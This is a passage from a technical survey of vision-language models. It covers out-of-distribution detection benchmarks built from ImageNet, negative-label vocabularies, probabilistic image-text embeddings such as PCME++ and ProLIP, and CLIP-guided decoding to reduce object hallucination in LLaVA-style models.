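Noda and colleagues built ImageNet-X, their test with related classes, entirely from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes WordNet groups under 558 parent categories. The team divided the classes under each parent between the known and OOD sides and balanced the totals, which gave 500 classes and 25,000 images per side. Both sides therefore share the same image source, but not every class has a close relative on the other side. With 558 parents for 1,000 classes, at least 116 classes must be the only one under their parent.

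NegLabel had the highest AUROC with the usual OOD images but did slightly worse than MCM on ImageNet-X, probably because its distant words rarely include siblings of the known classes. EOE and CLIPN both reached 77.1%, almost three points more than MCM.

Noda and colleagues also tested the methods on SSB-hard and NINCO combined. AUROC was 63.7% for MCM, 70.4% for NegLabel, and 82.5% for CLIPN. These numbers are hard to interpret because SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images as NINCO, and the audit removed 48% of the SSB-hard sample.

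ImageNet-X also has a contamination problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. An OOD image can therefore contain an object from a known class.

### ImageNet photographs that show no ImageNet class

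Volkov and colleagues' new labels, called ReImageNet, also revealed that some validation images had no correct label, even though they had been in ImageNet since 2012. Rozumnyi and colleagues used these as the OOD images in a new kind of benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its known and OOD images come from the same source, and people had already mistaken the OOD images for members of a known class.

ReImageNet's annotators had left 2,597 images without a class, 474 of them marked "no ImageNet-1k class" and the others "uncertain". For each image, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence:

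- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could choose an ImageNet class or propose another name
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label.

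Two annotators judged every image independently. They marked it as OOD only if no ImageNet object was visible anywhere and they could name what it showed. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

This left 655 OOD images, 1.3% of the validation set, showing 522 different things. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as having no class, 197 did have one, so a single round of checking can be unreliable.

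In 358 of the images, the subject is a close relative of the original label. For instance, a tayra was labelled "weasel" and a concert tuba "French horn". The other 297 show more surprising errors, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". Animals make up 58% of the set. The annotators had experience with large labelling projects but weren't necessarily zoologists, so some species names may be wrong. An image with the wrong name is still OOD as long as its true class isn't on ImageNet's list.

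### How eight image-text models did

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight contrastive models, using the remaining 48,365 unambiguous validation images as examples of the known classes. The table gives each model's best FPR95 and best AUROC across seven scores that use only the known labels. AIMv2 is a model from Apple. The accuracies are higher than those usually reported for ImageNet because ReImageNet accepts any correct label for an image with several objects.

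| Model | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2% | 82.9% | 76.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 | 86.6% | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| Perception Encoder L/14 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 88.5% | 72.5% | 81.1% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 87.8% | 71.8% | 80.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 88.6% | 71.8% | 81.0% |

More accurate models detect these images better, but even the best ones accept more than 70% of them. Under the bell-curve formula, the FPR95 figures correspond to a separation of about half a standard deviation for CLIP-B/16 and about one standard deviation for SigLIP 2. With only 655 images, the sampling error of an FPR95 is up to about 3.9 points either way, so the order of the last three models is unreliable.

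Classifiers trained on ImageNet did somewhat better. The best was a linear layer on the image encoder DINOv3, with an FPR95 of 64.4%. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, nearly four times its FPR95 on NINCO.

The seven scores for the image-text models all used τ = 0.01, including the one that Rozumnyi and colleagues call MCM. Ming and colleagues' MCM uses τ = 1, which worked much better with the usual OOD images. Using τ = 1 may not help here, because an image of a close relative of a known class matches its best label better than the average label by almost as much as an image of a true member does. At τ = 0.01, an image of an unlisted dog breed can at least get a lower score by matching several listed breeds equally well. Without a test at τ = 1, the table doesn't establish the lowest FPR95 that known labels alone can achieve.

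### Five vocabularies

The same study compared four sets of negative labels. The first contained 5,000 WordNet words chosen by NegLabel's method, and the second contained 500 categories from EOE's prompt for fine-grained tasks. For the third, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 "siblings" of each known class, meaning things that are easy to confuse with the class but lie just outside it. Suitable siblings for "German shepherd" would be "Dutch shepherd" and "Bohemian shepherd". About 19,600 siblings remained after they removed known class names and their synonyms. The fourth set contained the 522 true names of the OOD images. The table gives the FPR95 for each set.

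| Model | Known labels only | WordNet | EOE | Siblings | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 60.6% | 15.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
| Perception Encoder L/14 | 76.2% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
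| SigLIP SO400M | 71.8% | 74.0% | 66.6% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Average | 77.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

WordNet words helped by only 3.2 points on average and made two models worse. The siblings helped every model. With them, seven of the eight models did better than all the classifiers trained on ImageNet, though those classifiers didn't use negative labels.

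EOE was unstable across sets of generated categories, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points in average FPR95, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for the siblings. Its average FPR95 also depended on the prompt. It was 78.4% with the prompt for far-OOD images and 83.4% with the one for near-OOD images, and the latter is worse than using no negative labels. Despite its name, the near-OOD prompt specifies similar-looking things from different domains, which rules out most siblings.

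The siblings are a poor choice when the unfamiliar images are far from the known classes. On the iNaturalist plants, average FPR95 was 1.2% with WordNet words and 40.4% with siblings. Combining the two lists gave 5.2% on iNaturalist and 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where siblings alone gave almost the same result. On NINCO, the combined list had an FPR95 of 40.7%, compared with 44.9% for WordNet and 50.4% for siblings. Combining the lists is a good choice for a user who doesn't know what images to expect, although it did worse on the scenes in Places, with an FPR95 of 63.1% compared with 47.7% for WordNet alone.

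### Is the vocabulary really the bottleneck?

From the results with the true names, Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that "the representation suffices, and the negative vocabulary is the bottleneck". The results show that the embeddings of recent models contain enough information to tell a tayra from a weasel once both names are on the list. But better encoders also help, since CLIP-B/16 still has an FPR95 of 33.6% with the same names.

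But supplying the names turns detection into classification. A detector normally has to reject an image of a tayra even though nobody anticipated tayras. With the true names, it only has to choose between "tayra" and the known labels, which is the task contrastive models are trained for. The 6.0% is therefore a limit for a user who can predict every unfamiliar class, and perhaps no method can get near it without that knowledge.

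*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* contains a similar experiment with images instead of names. A linear classifier on ResNet-50 features, trained with half of the OOD images from SSB-hard, separated the other half from ImageNet with an AUROC of 96.8%. The best ordinary detection score reached 77.2%. The same procedure gave 98.7% for ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted images of known classes. A classifier trained on OOD examples can therefore separate them from ImageNet well even when the difference has nothing to do with class.

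The list of true names contains the right name for every OOD image, but it also leaves out about 19,000 wrong names that are in the list of siblings. Wrong names make detection somewhat worse because they can match images of known classes and force the threshold down. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used every sibling from ten rounds of generation, about 74 per class, FPR95 rose from around 59% to 60.9%. Adding the 522 true names to the full list of siblings would separate the two effects. If FPR95 stayed low, missing names would be the main problem, but if it rose a lot, a longer vocabulary would have limited value even if it contained every right name.

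The benchmark includes only images for which the annotators agreed on a specific name, so the 980 ambiguous images are missing. This favours the test with true names, because every remaining image has a name that fits. GPT-5.4 also helped the annotators identify the images and later wrote the siblings. Images that it can name may therefore be overrepresented, which would give GPT-5.4's vocabulary an advantage over WordNet's.

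In another respect, the selection makes the benchmark harder than most real collections, because every image had already misled the people who built ImageNet. Images that aren't close relatives of their original label were also difficult. Using the highest softmax probability, the eight models accepted an average of 75.6% of them, compared with 83.1% of the close relatives. An FPR95 of 70% on Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore doesn't mean that a detector would accept 70% of all unlisted breeds or instruments.

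For cleaning up a dataset like ImageNet, though, these are the images that matter, and they are rare. With SigLIP 2 and the siblings, the threshold that accepts 95% of known images would flag about 319 of the 655 OOD images and some 2,400 correctly included ones, so roughly one in nine flagged images would be OOD. With the true names, one in five flagged images would be OOD.

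## Embeddings that represent ambiguity

The caption "a pet" fits millions of photographs, and a photograph of a busy street has many correct captions. CLIP represents each caption and photograph as a single vector of length 1, so the embedding of "a pet" does not itself show how vague the phrase is.

In an ideal CLIP, a caption's vagueness would show only in its similarities to images. The model's logits would equal log r plus a constant, where r is how many times more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. If "a pet" fits one web image in ten, r is about 10 for each image it fits. For a caption that fits one image in a million, r can reach a million. At a logit scale of 100, the highest cosines for "a pet" would then be about 0.115 lower than those for the more specific caption, but a user would have to compare "a pet" with many images to notice.

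The training data add to the problem because they record only a few of the true matches. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (Chun, 2023) gives the example of two captions, written for different photographs, that both describe a snowboarder jumping. A dataset counts each caption as a match only for its own photograph, although the two captions say almost the same thing. MS-COCO, a standard retrieval dataset, counts 88.2% of the images that fit a caption and 72.1% of the captions that fit an image as mismatches.

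### Ambiguity and ignorance

Ambiguity, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, is a property of the input, so "a pet" stays vague however much data a model trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and shrinks with more relevant data. For example, a model that has seen few sketches may misread a clear sketch of a cat.

A model can learn to predict ambiguity from contradictory labels, because similar captions count as right for an image in one case and wrong in another. The labels don't show what the model hasn't learned, so researchers estimate this ignorance from how much the output would change under other weights that fit the training data about as well, or from how far an input lies from the training data.

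### From points to Gaussians

A probabilistic embedding represents ambiguity by giving each input a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension. The mean corresponds to the usual embedding, and a vague input should get large variances.

Pishdad, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations*, added variances to two existing retrieval models by duplicating their trainable output layers. They kept the models' usual loss and replaced the similarity between points with one between Gaussians. PCME (2021), by Chun and four co-authors, used a new loss instead. It defined the probability of a match as the average of

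sigmoid(−a·‖z − z′‖ + b)

over random points z and z′ from the two Gaussians, where a and b are learned numbers. This average has no exact formula, so PCME drew eight points from each Gaussian and computed 64 distances for every image-caption pair.

Chun's PCME++ moves the average inside the sigmoid, where it has an exact solution. The difference between two independent Gaussian points is itself Gaussian, with mean μ − μ′ and variances σ² + σ′². Its expected squared length is

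d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Σ(σ² + σ′²),

where the sum runs over the dimensions. The match probability is sigmoid(−a·d + b), and training minimizes the ordinary yes-or-no cross-entropy over all pairs in a batch. PCME took 33% longer to train in Chun's comparison. It also gave more weight to pairs that it already ranked as the labels said, which is harmful when many labels are wrong.

### A vague caption in two dimensions

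Suppose a photograph of a dog has mean (1, 0) and one of a cat has mean (0, 1), both with zero variance. Let a and b both be 5, their initial values in Chun's training. The caption "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" always counts as a match for the dog photograph, so the loss moves the caption's mean to (1, 0) and shrinks its variance towards zero.

The caption "a pet" fits both photographs equally well, and its mean lies halfway between them on the circle, at (0.71, 0.71). The squared distance to each photograph is 0.59. With no variance, the match probability would be 0.89. But if "a pet" is labeled a match for such photographs only a quarter of the time, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.25, which requires d = 1.22. The caption's variances must therefore add up to 1.22 − 0.59 = 0.63.

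| Caption | Mean | Total variance | d to dog, d to cat | Match probability, dog and cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0, 2 | 0.993, 0.007 |
| "a pet" | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.63 | 1.22, 1.22 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Chun ran a larger experiment of this kind with three classes of points, in which 30% of the points randomly counted as members of one of two classes. After training, the average variance was 3.05 for these points and 1.68 for the others. With the Wasserstein distance, which replaces the summed variances with Σ(σ − σ′)², the averages were 2.80 and 2.69. That distance is smaller when the two spreads are closer to equal, so minimizing it doesn't require clear matches to have small variances.

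The means can represent the ambiguity instead of the variances. With a third dimension, "a pet" could have zero variance and a mean at (0.39, 0.39, 0.83), which is also 1.22 from both photographs. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so how much of the ambiguity the variances represent depends on other parts of the training.

One of those parts is a penalty that keeps the variances from collapsing to zero. Raising its weight from a tenth of the standard value to ten times the standard value increased Chun's measure of average uncertainty from 1.1 to 37.6, but changed Recall@1, the share of searches whose first result is a recorded match, only from 55.4% to 53.6%. The size of a variance therefore means little by itself. Variances can rank inputs within one model, but they are not probabilities.

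### What the variances add to retrieval

An input's variance affects d only through its total. A caption's variance adds the same amount to its distance from every image, so it can't change which image ranks first. In effect, PCME++ is a point embedding with one extra learned number per input that makes the input a better or worse match for everything.

Chun fine-tuned CLIP encoders on COCO with several losses. The table gives Recall@1 on all 5,000 test images, averaged over searches for images and for captions. VSE∞ is a point method that trains on the hardest mismatch in each batch.

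| Method | CLIP-B/32 | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 40.3% | 42.7% | 46.4% |
| CLIP's own loss | 53.0% | 59.3% | 45.9% |
| VSE∞ | 55.2% | 60.7% | 22.7% |
| PCME | 53.0% | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| PCME++ | 55.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% |

PCME++ has a large lead only with the largest encoder, where both point methods broke down. Chun attributes this to a large encoder's ability to fit the false mismatches. But he had tuned the training settings on VSE∞ with the smallest encoder and kept them for all the others, so a different learning rate might have prevented the breakdown.

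A version of PCME++ that uses only the means reached 55.2% and 61.0% with the two smaller encoders, almost the same as the full method. The variances helped a little on ECCV Caption, which restores many of the matches missing from the COCO test's labels, raising mean average precision by 0.6 and 0.9 points. Most of the gain over CLIP's loss seems to come from other parts of the method, such as its pairwise loss and its treatment of probable missing matches.

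### ProLIP: probabilistic training from scratch

In *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a probabilistic model, ProLIP, from scratch, whereas PCME++ starts from an already trained CLIP. They used the roughly 1.1 billion images they could download from DataComp-1B, a filtered web collection. Each encoder receives one additional input, an uncertainty token, and its output at that position gives the logarithms of the variances. The token adds about 0.3 million parameters to a B/16 encoder, compared with 20.7 million for a separate module like the one in PCME++.

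The main loss resembles SigLIP's, with the logit

a·(μ·μ′ − ½·Σ(σ² + σ′²)) + b.

When each model was trained on 1.28 billion samples, ProLIP-B/16 classified 67.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 67.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP. Its average over 38 tasks was 57.9%, against 57.1% for CLIP, though it was slightly worse at retrieval. Modelling ambiguity therefore did not reduce accuracy at this scale, and improved it only slightly. Training on ten times as many samples raised ProLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 74.6%.

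ProLIP also has an inclusion loss, which is meant to make the Gaussian of a general input cover that of a specific one. For densities p₁ and p₂, it raises

H(1 ⊂ 2) = log ∫ p₁²·p₂ − log ∫ p₁·p₂²

when the second input should contain the first. Chun and colleagues apply it to two kinds of pairs. A caption should contain its image, and an input with 75% of its tokens hidden should contain the complete one.

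In one dimension, if both means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, H is 0.49, so the narrow Gaussian counts as contained in the wide one. Moving the means 10 apart should end the containment, but H rises to about 6. Working out the integrals shows that the sign of H depends only on which Gaussian is wider. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so the test can't return "no" in both directions, although Chun and colleagues say it does when neither Gaussian contains the other. In effect, the loss trains the model to give captions larger variances than images, and incomplete inputs larger variances than complete ones. The main loss has to keep the means together.

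### What ProLIP's variances track

This matters for interpreting ProLIP's variances, because the loss trains them to behave in some of the ways that seem intuitive. Captions have larger variances than images in the finished model. In smaller training runs without the inclusion loss, images had the larger variances, averaging 0.33 compared with 0.07 for captions. With the full loss, the averages were 0.009 for images and 0.225 for captions.

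In ProLIP, short, general captions have the largest variances. In a collection of about 3 million captions, "film series" had the highest. Chun and colleagues also used sets of four increasingly specific captions, such as "water sports", "kite surfing" and two fuller descriptions. In 90.0% of neighbouring pairs, the more general caption had the larger variance. Some very long captions made of repeated advertising phrases also had large variances, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. These captions evidently have large variances because they give little information about a picture.

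Image variances are harder to interpret. A detailed scene gets a small variance, while an image of a single object on a white background tends to get a large one, perhaps because its caption could be a product name, a description or the text printed on the object.

The variance ProLIP assigns to an image does not always predict classification errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, image variance had a correlation of −0.98 with accuracy, so more uncertain images were misclassified more often. On ImageNet the correlation was +0.98, so the least uncertain images were misclassified most often. Chun and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's mix of plain product pictures, which are easy to classify, and cluttered scenes, which are harder. They consider the variances correct as measures of uncertainty about captions, but warn against reading them as classification uncertainty.

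ProLIP's uncertainty rises when images are adversarially attacked, but at first the rise is too small to give much warning of the lost accuracy. One attack step lowered accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 72.9% to 20.0%, while average image uncertainty rose only from 0.0147 to 0.0149. After 40 steps, accuracy was 2.5% and uncertainty was 0.0190.

In zero-shot classification, an image's variance doesn't affect confidence, because it lowers every label's logit by the same amount and cancels in the softmax. A label's variance does affect confidence, because it lowers only that label's logit. At a scale of 100, if one label's total variance is 0.02 larger than another's, its logit is lowered by 1 relative to the other's for every image. Neither Chun's paper on PCME++ nor the one on ProLIP reports an ECE, so it is unknown whether label variance improves calibration.

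### Choosing prompts and training data

Variances can also help choose among prompt templates. For PCME++, Chun discarded the most uncertain templates for each ImageNet class, which raised accuracy from 34.2% to 41.8%. But he used the test images and their labels to choose how many templates to keep for each class, as he acknowledges. When he kept the same number for every class, the gain was 0.04 points.

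ProLIP gained 0.03 points from filtering templates by variance. A more elaborate method weights the templates by how well they explain images of the class. It raised accuracy by only 0.12 points without labelled images, but from 74.6% to 75.6% with five per class, so the labelled images contribute far more here than the variances do. For "black-footed ferret", the template "a photo of my {}." received more than half the weight, because most of the pictures show pets.

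Chun and colleagues also used ProLIP to filter 12.8 million noisy image-caption pairs. A model trained on the pairs whose image and caption ProLIP scored as closest averaged 15.4% over the benchmark tasks, compared with 15.1% for pairs chosen with an ordinary CLIP-L/14 and 13.2% without filtering. The difference between the two filters is too small to attribute to the variances.

### Adding uncertainty to a finished CLIP

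Most users can't afford to retrain CLIP. Uddeshya Upadhyay and colleagues proposed ProbVLM for this situation in 2023. It trains a small network, called an adapter, to turn each frozen embedding into a distribution whose spread represents ambiguity. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, ProbVLM runs the adapter repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much its output varies. Since the encoder stays the same in every run, this measures the adapter's uncertainty and only indirectly CLIP's.

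Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, apply Bayesian statistics to CLIP itself. Their method, BayesVLM, treats the last layer of each encoder, a matrix that projects features into the shared space, as uncertain:

1. Centre a Gaussian on the trained weights of each matrix.
2. Estimate from a sample of training data how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Where it rises sharply, the data determine the weights well and the Gaussian is narrow.
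3. Work out the mean and variance of the cosine between an image and each label.
4. Carry this distribution through to the label probabilities.

A Laplace approximation accounts for uncertainty in the logits. If "dog" leads "cat" by 3 logits and there are no other labels, the probability of "dog" is 0.95. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3 logits, averaging over the possible leads lowers that probability to about 0.80. This correction can be large for one image and small for the next, unlike that of temperature scaling, which takes much less computation.

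Baumann and colleagues report better calibration on several zero-shot benchmarks and fewer confident mistakes on EuroSAT's satellite images. They also use the uncertainty estimates to choose which images a person should label for fine-tuning, which reduced errors after tuning. However, the method treats everything before the last layer as exact. If the earlier layers map a photo of a fox to features typical of a dog, the method may estimate little uncertainty.

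Other methods need labelled images. *BayesAdapter* (2024) replaces the single weight estimate in a few-shot adapter with a distribution over weights. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, fit a Gaussian to the image features of each class, from as few as 10 images, to check whether a new image is consistent with its predicted class. They report better error detection than earlier probabilistic methods on ImageNet and four specialized datasets. Their score is based on variation within a class, which is more directly related to whether a label is wrong than the number of captions that would suit the image.

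### Ambiguity and ignorance from one density

*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju et al., 2026) models the joint distribution of CLIP's image and text embeddings. It trains a network to turn random points on a sphere into realistic embeddings, either unconditionally or for a given caption or image. The network can then compute p(x), the density of images in general, and p(x | y), the density of images that go with caption y.

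Their measure of a caption's ambiguity is

−E[ log( p(x | y) / p(x) ) ],

averaged over images x that go with the caption. The ratio is r again, this time computed between embeddings. If a caption fits one image in ten equally well, the score is −2.3. If it fits one in a million, the score is −13.8. A completely uninformative caption gets 0, the highest possible value. Unlike a single Gaussian, the density can have several separate peaks, for example one for dogs and one for cats.

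The measure of ignorance is −log p(x, y), where y is the label that CLIP predicts for image x. It is high if the image is unusual or if such images are rarely paired with that label.

### Do the scores predict errors?

Nautiyal and colleagues trained their method and several others on the same million image-caption pairs. They sorted the searches in each test into ten groups by ambiguity and computed the rank correlation between a group's ambiguity and its Recall@1. A useful ambiguity score gives a correlation near −1. The table shows the results for finding images from captions with a CLIP-H/14 model. GroVE and AsymVLM also put a single-peaked distribution around each embedding, and the two versions of AsymVLM use different distributions on the sphere.

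| Method | Flickr30k | COCO | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.82 |
| AsymVLM, von Mises–Fisher | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.76 | +0.31 |
| AsymVLM, power spherical | −0.95 | −0.99 | −0.92 | +0.66 |
| GroVE | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| GeoFlowVLM | −0.94 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

The results in the first two columns look better than they are because Flickr30k and COCO record only one correct image per caption. A vague caption will often be scored as a failure even when the search returns an image that fits it. Chun found this with PCME++, whose uncertainty had a correlation of −0.94 with recall on COCO. The items it returned for uncertain inputs were often plausible matches that were missing from the labels. On these datasets, a good correlation mostly shows that a score predicts where the labels are incomplete.

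For birds and flowers, any image of the right species counts as correct, so a failed search is more likely to be the model's error. GeoFlowVLM did best there with CLIP. With SigLIP, ProbVLM and both versions of AsymVLM also had correlations between −0.92 and −0.99, so an adapter that works with one encoder may fail with another. GeoFlowVLM's correlations were weaker for searches from images to captions, ranging from −0.44 to −0.96.

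Nautiyal and colleagues used GeoFlowVLM's measure of ignorance to discard 90% of the images in each classification dataset. On ImageNet with CLIP-H/14, accuracy on the remaining images was 83.9%, compared with 82.3% for REPVLM, which models image and text densities separately, and 81.2% for ProbVLM. With SigLIP, ProbVLM did best, at 83.5% compared with 81.0% for GeoFlowVLM.

These results are modest given how many images are discarded. An openly trained CLIP H/14 classifies about 78% of ImageNet correctly without discarding any, and a perfect uncertainty score would leave only correct answers. Nautiyal and colleagues compare their score with other trained density and dropout methods, but not with the softmax confidence that CLIP provides without extra training. If that confidence were calibrated and exceeded 0.95 for a tenth of the images, keeping those images would give an accuracy of at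 least 95%. Until someone runs that comparison, we know that the scores contain information about errors, but not whether they add any to what the softmax confidence already provides.

### Do they detect unfamiliar images?

The PCME++ and ProLIP papers don't test OOD detection, and ProLIP's image variances would probably do badly at it. A wolf or a dog against a white background should get a large variance, while a wolf in a detailed forest scene should get a small one, so a threshold on variance would separate images by composition rather than by whether they are OOD.

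Nautiyal and colleagues tested whether the image density could separate held-out web images from the images in five classification datasets. It did about as well as REPVLM's density and better than ProbVLM. But the test measures the difference between image sources and doesn't involve candidate labels, so a photograph of a dog from ImageNet counts as unfamiliar even if "dog" is on the user's list.

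Unlike a similarity score, the Bayesian variance of an image embedding also doesn't depend on the candidate labels. In BayesVLM, this variance is large when the image's features are rare in the sample of training data. Wolves are common on the web, so a clear photograph of one should get a small variance even if "wolf" isn't one of the candidate labels.

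## What generative multimodal models can use from the encoder

Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, receive the image through a contrastive encoder such as CLIP's. Because of how engineers connect the encoder to the language model, the language model doesn't receive the encoder's confidence or OOD score, although either would be useful.

### How an encoder feeds a language model

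LLaVA, an open model from 2023, set the pattern for many later ones. LLaVA-1.5 works as follows:

1. CLIP's L/14 image encoder divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. The software takes each patch's features from a late layer, the last but one.
3. A small trained network, the projector, converts the features of each patch into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words.
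4. The language model processes these 576 visual tokens together with the user's question and writes an answer word by word.

The best layer in step 2 varies between encoders, so *Perception Encoder* compares encoders with the best layer for each.

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built multimodal models from 70 encoders and three small language models. They followed the usual recipe, training the projector alone on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The accuracy of a linear classifier on an encoder's features predicted the resulting models' benchmark scores only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59. A better predictor, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.90, was whether images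 that are close together in the encoder's space have captions that are close together in the language model's space.

LLaVA's design leaves out the text encoder, the pooled image embedding and the logit scale, which produce CLIP's probabilities. The language model doesn't receive the cosine similarity between the image and a label, so fitting a temperature to CLIP or adding negative labels has no effect on LLaVA's answers. The confidence of an answer is the product of its word probabilities, which come from a softmax over the language model's vocabulary. Anyone who wants CLIP's similarity has to compute it separately, but this takes little extra computation for one sentence because the image encoder runs anyway.

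The choice of encoder still affects the model's answers. POPE is a common test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 answered 82.2% of its questions correctly with a CLIP-B/16 encoder and 86.4% with SigLIP SO400M. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compares three frozen encoders on questions about documents. SigLIP scored 31.3%, CLIP 24.9% and DFN 23.1%, even though DFN classifies ImageNet slightly better than SigLIP.

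### Choosing sentences by their similarity to the picture

Multimodal models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that image-text similarity generally detects sentences with such errors better than the generator's own likelihood does. In all three generators they studied, later sentences contained more invented objects, and likelihood was less useful in those sentences. Likelihood was also higher on COCO, which developers often use for fine-tuning, than on pictures of objects that COCO lacks. Similarity was more stable across sentence positions and datasets.

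Their method, CLIP-guided decoding, uses similarity while the generator writes:

1. Keep up to three partial descriptions of the picture.
2. Let the generator propose three next sentences for each, which gives nine candidates.
3. Score every candidate and keep the best three.
4. Repeat until the descriptions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

The score of a description with sentences s₁ to s_t is

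(1 − α)·(average log probability per token) + α·(average cosine between the image and each sentence),

with α = 0.99. At this setting, a difference of 0.1 in average log probability counts only as much as a difference of 0.001 in cosine. The generator still keeps the text fluent, because it proposes every sentence. The method needs neither a softmax nor calibration, since it compares only texts for the same picture.

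The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.

| How the description was chosen | Descriptions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| Likelihood only (α = 0) | 45.1% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP similarity only (α = 1) | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| Both (α = 0.99) | 29.7% | 8.1% |
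| Both, with LLaVA's own CLIP instead of SigLIP | 32.8% | 8.8% |

The guided descriptions were slightly shorter (77 words against 80) and mentioned 79.0% of the objects in the picture instead of 81.3%. These changes are too small to explain the one-third drop in faulty descriptions. But the measure covers only COCO's 80 object categories, so it misses other inventions. Guidance also raised the time per picture from 3.8 to 19.1 seconds. Keeping one description and sampling three sentences took 7.1 seconds and left 37.7% of descriptions with an invented object.

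The last row is the most informative for someone who already runs LLaVA. LLaVA's own image encoder, paired again with CLIP's text encoder, removed most of the errors that SigLIP removed, so the generator evidently doesn't use everything the encoder provides. Deng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages some of the original visual ability. The image may also influence the generator less as its text grows, while CLIP compares each sentence with the image separately.

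CLIP is not generally more accurate than generative models at judging whether an object is in a picture. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which CLIP chose between two sentences for each picture, one naming an object in the picture and the other an absent object. On objects from POPE's easiest setting, CLIP chose correctly 83.3% of the time, while LLaVA answered 91.3% of the corresponding questions correctly. A less accurate model can still help if its mistakes differ from the generator's.

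### Checking each noun

A single cosine for a whole sentence can hide one wrong word. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, therefore average the cosine of the sentence with those of its N nouns:

( c(sentence) + Σ c(nounᵢ) ) / (N + 1).

Suppose a picture shows a dog on grass. "A dog on the grass" has a cosine of 0.28 with the image, and "a dog with a frisbee on the grass" has 0.29, perhaps because dogs and frisbees often appear together. The nouns have cosines of 0.26 for "dog", 0.22 for "grass" and 0.17 for "frisbee". Averaging each sentence's cosine with those of its nouns gives 0.253 for the correct sentence and 0.235 for the wrong one, so the correct sentence now ranks higher.

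This fine-grained CLIPScore was tested on OHD-Caps, a benchmark from *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024). The benchmark contains correct captions and altered versions in which a GPT model inserted absent objects or deleted present ones. The encoder passes if the original caption scores highest. The fine-grained score raised CLIP-L/14's accuracy on COCO images from 22.6% to 62.2% without further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions of this kind gave 84.0% with the ordinary score.

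Oh and Hwang conclude that the encoder's capacity may not be the main cause of hallucination. The experiment partly supports this, because the image embeddings were the same under both scores. But a fine-tuned CLIP doesn't necessarily improve a generator. In one case they cite, connecting a fine-tuned CLIP to a multimodal model lowered POPE accuracy from 85.4% to 81.2%. This may be because much of the improvement from fine-tuning is in the text encoder, which LLaVA-type models discard. In Oh and Hwang's own measurements, fine-tuning changed the text embeddings of faulty captions differently from those of correct ones.

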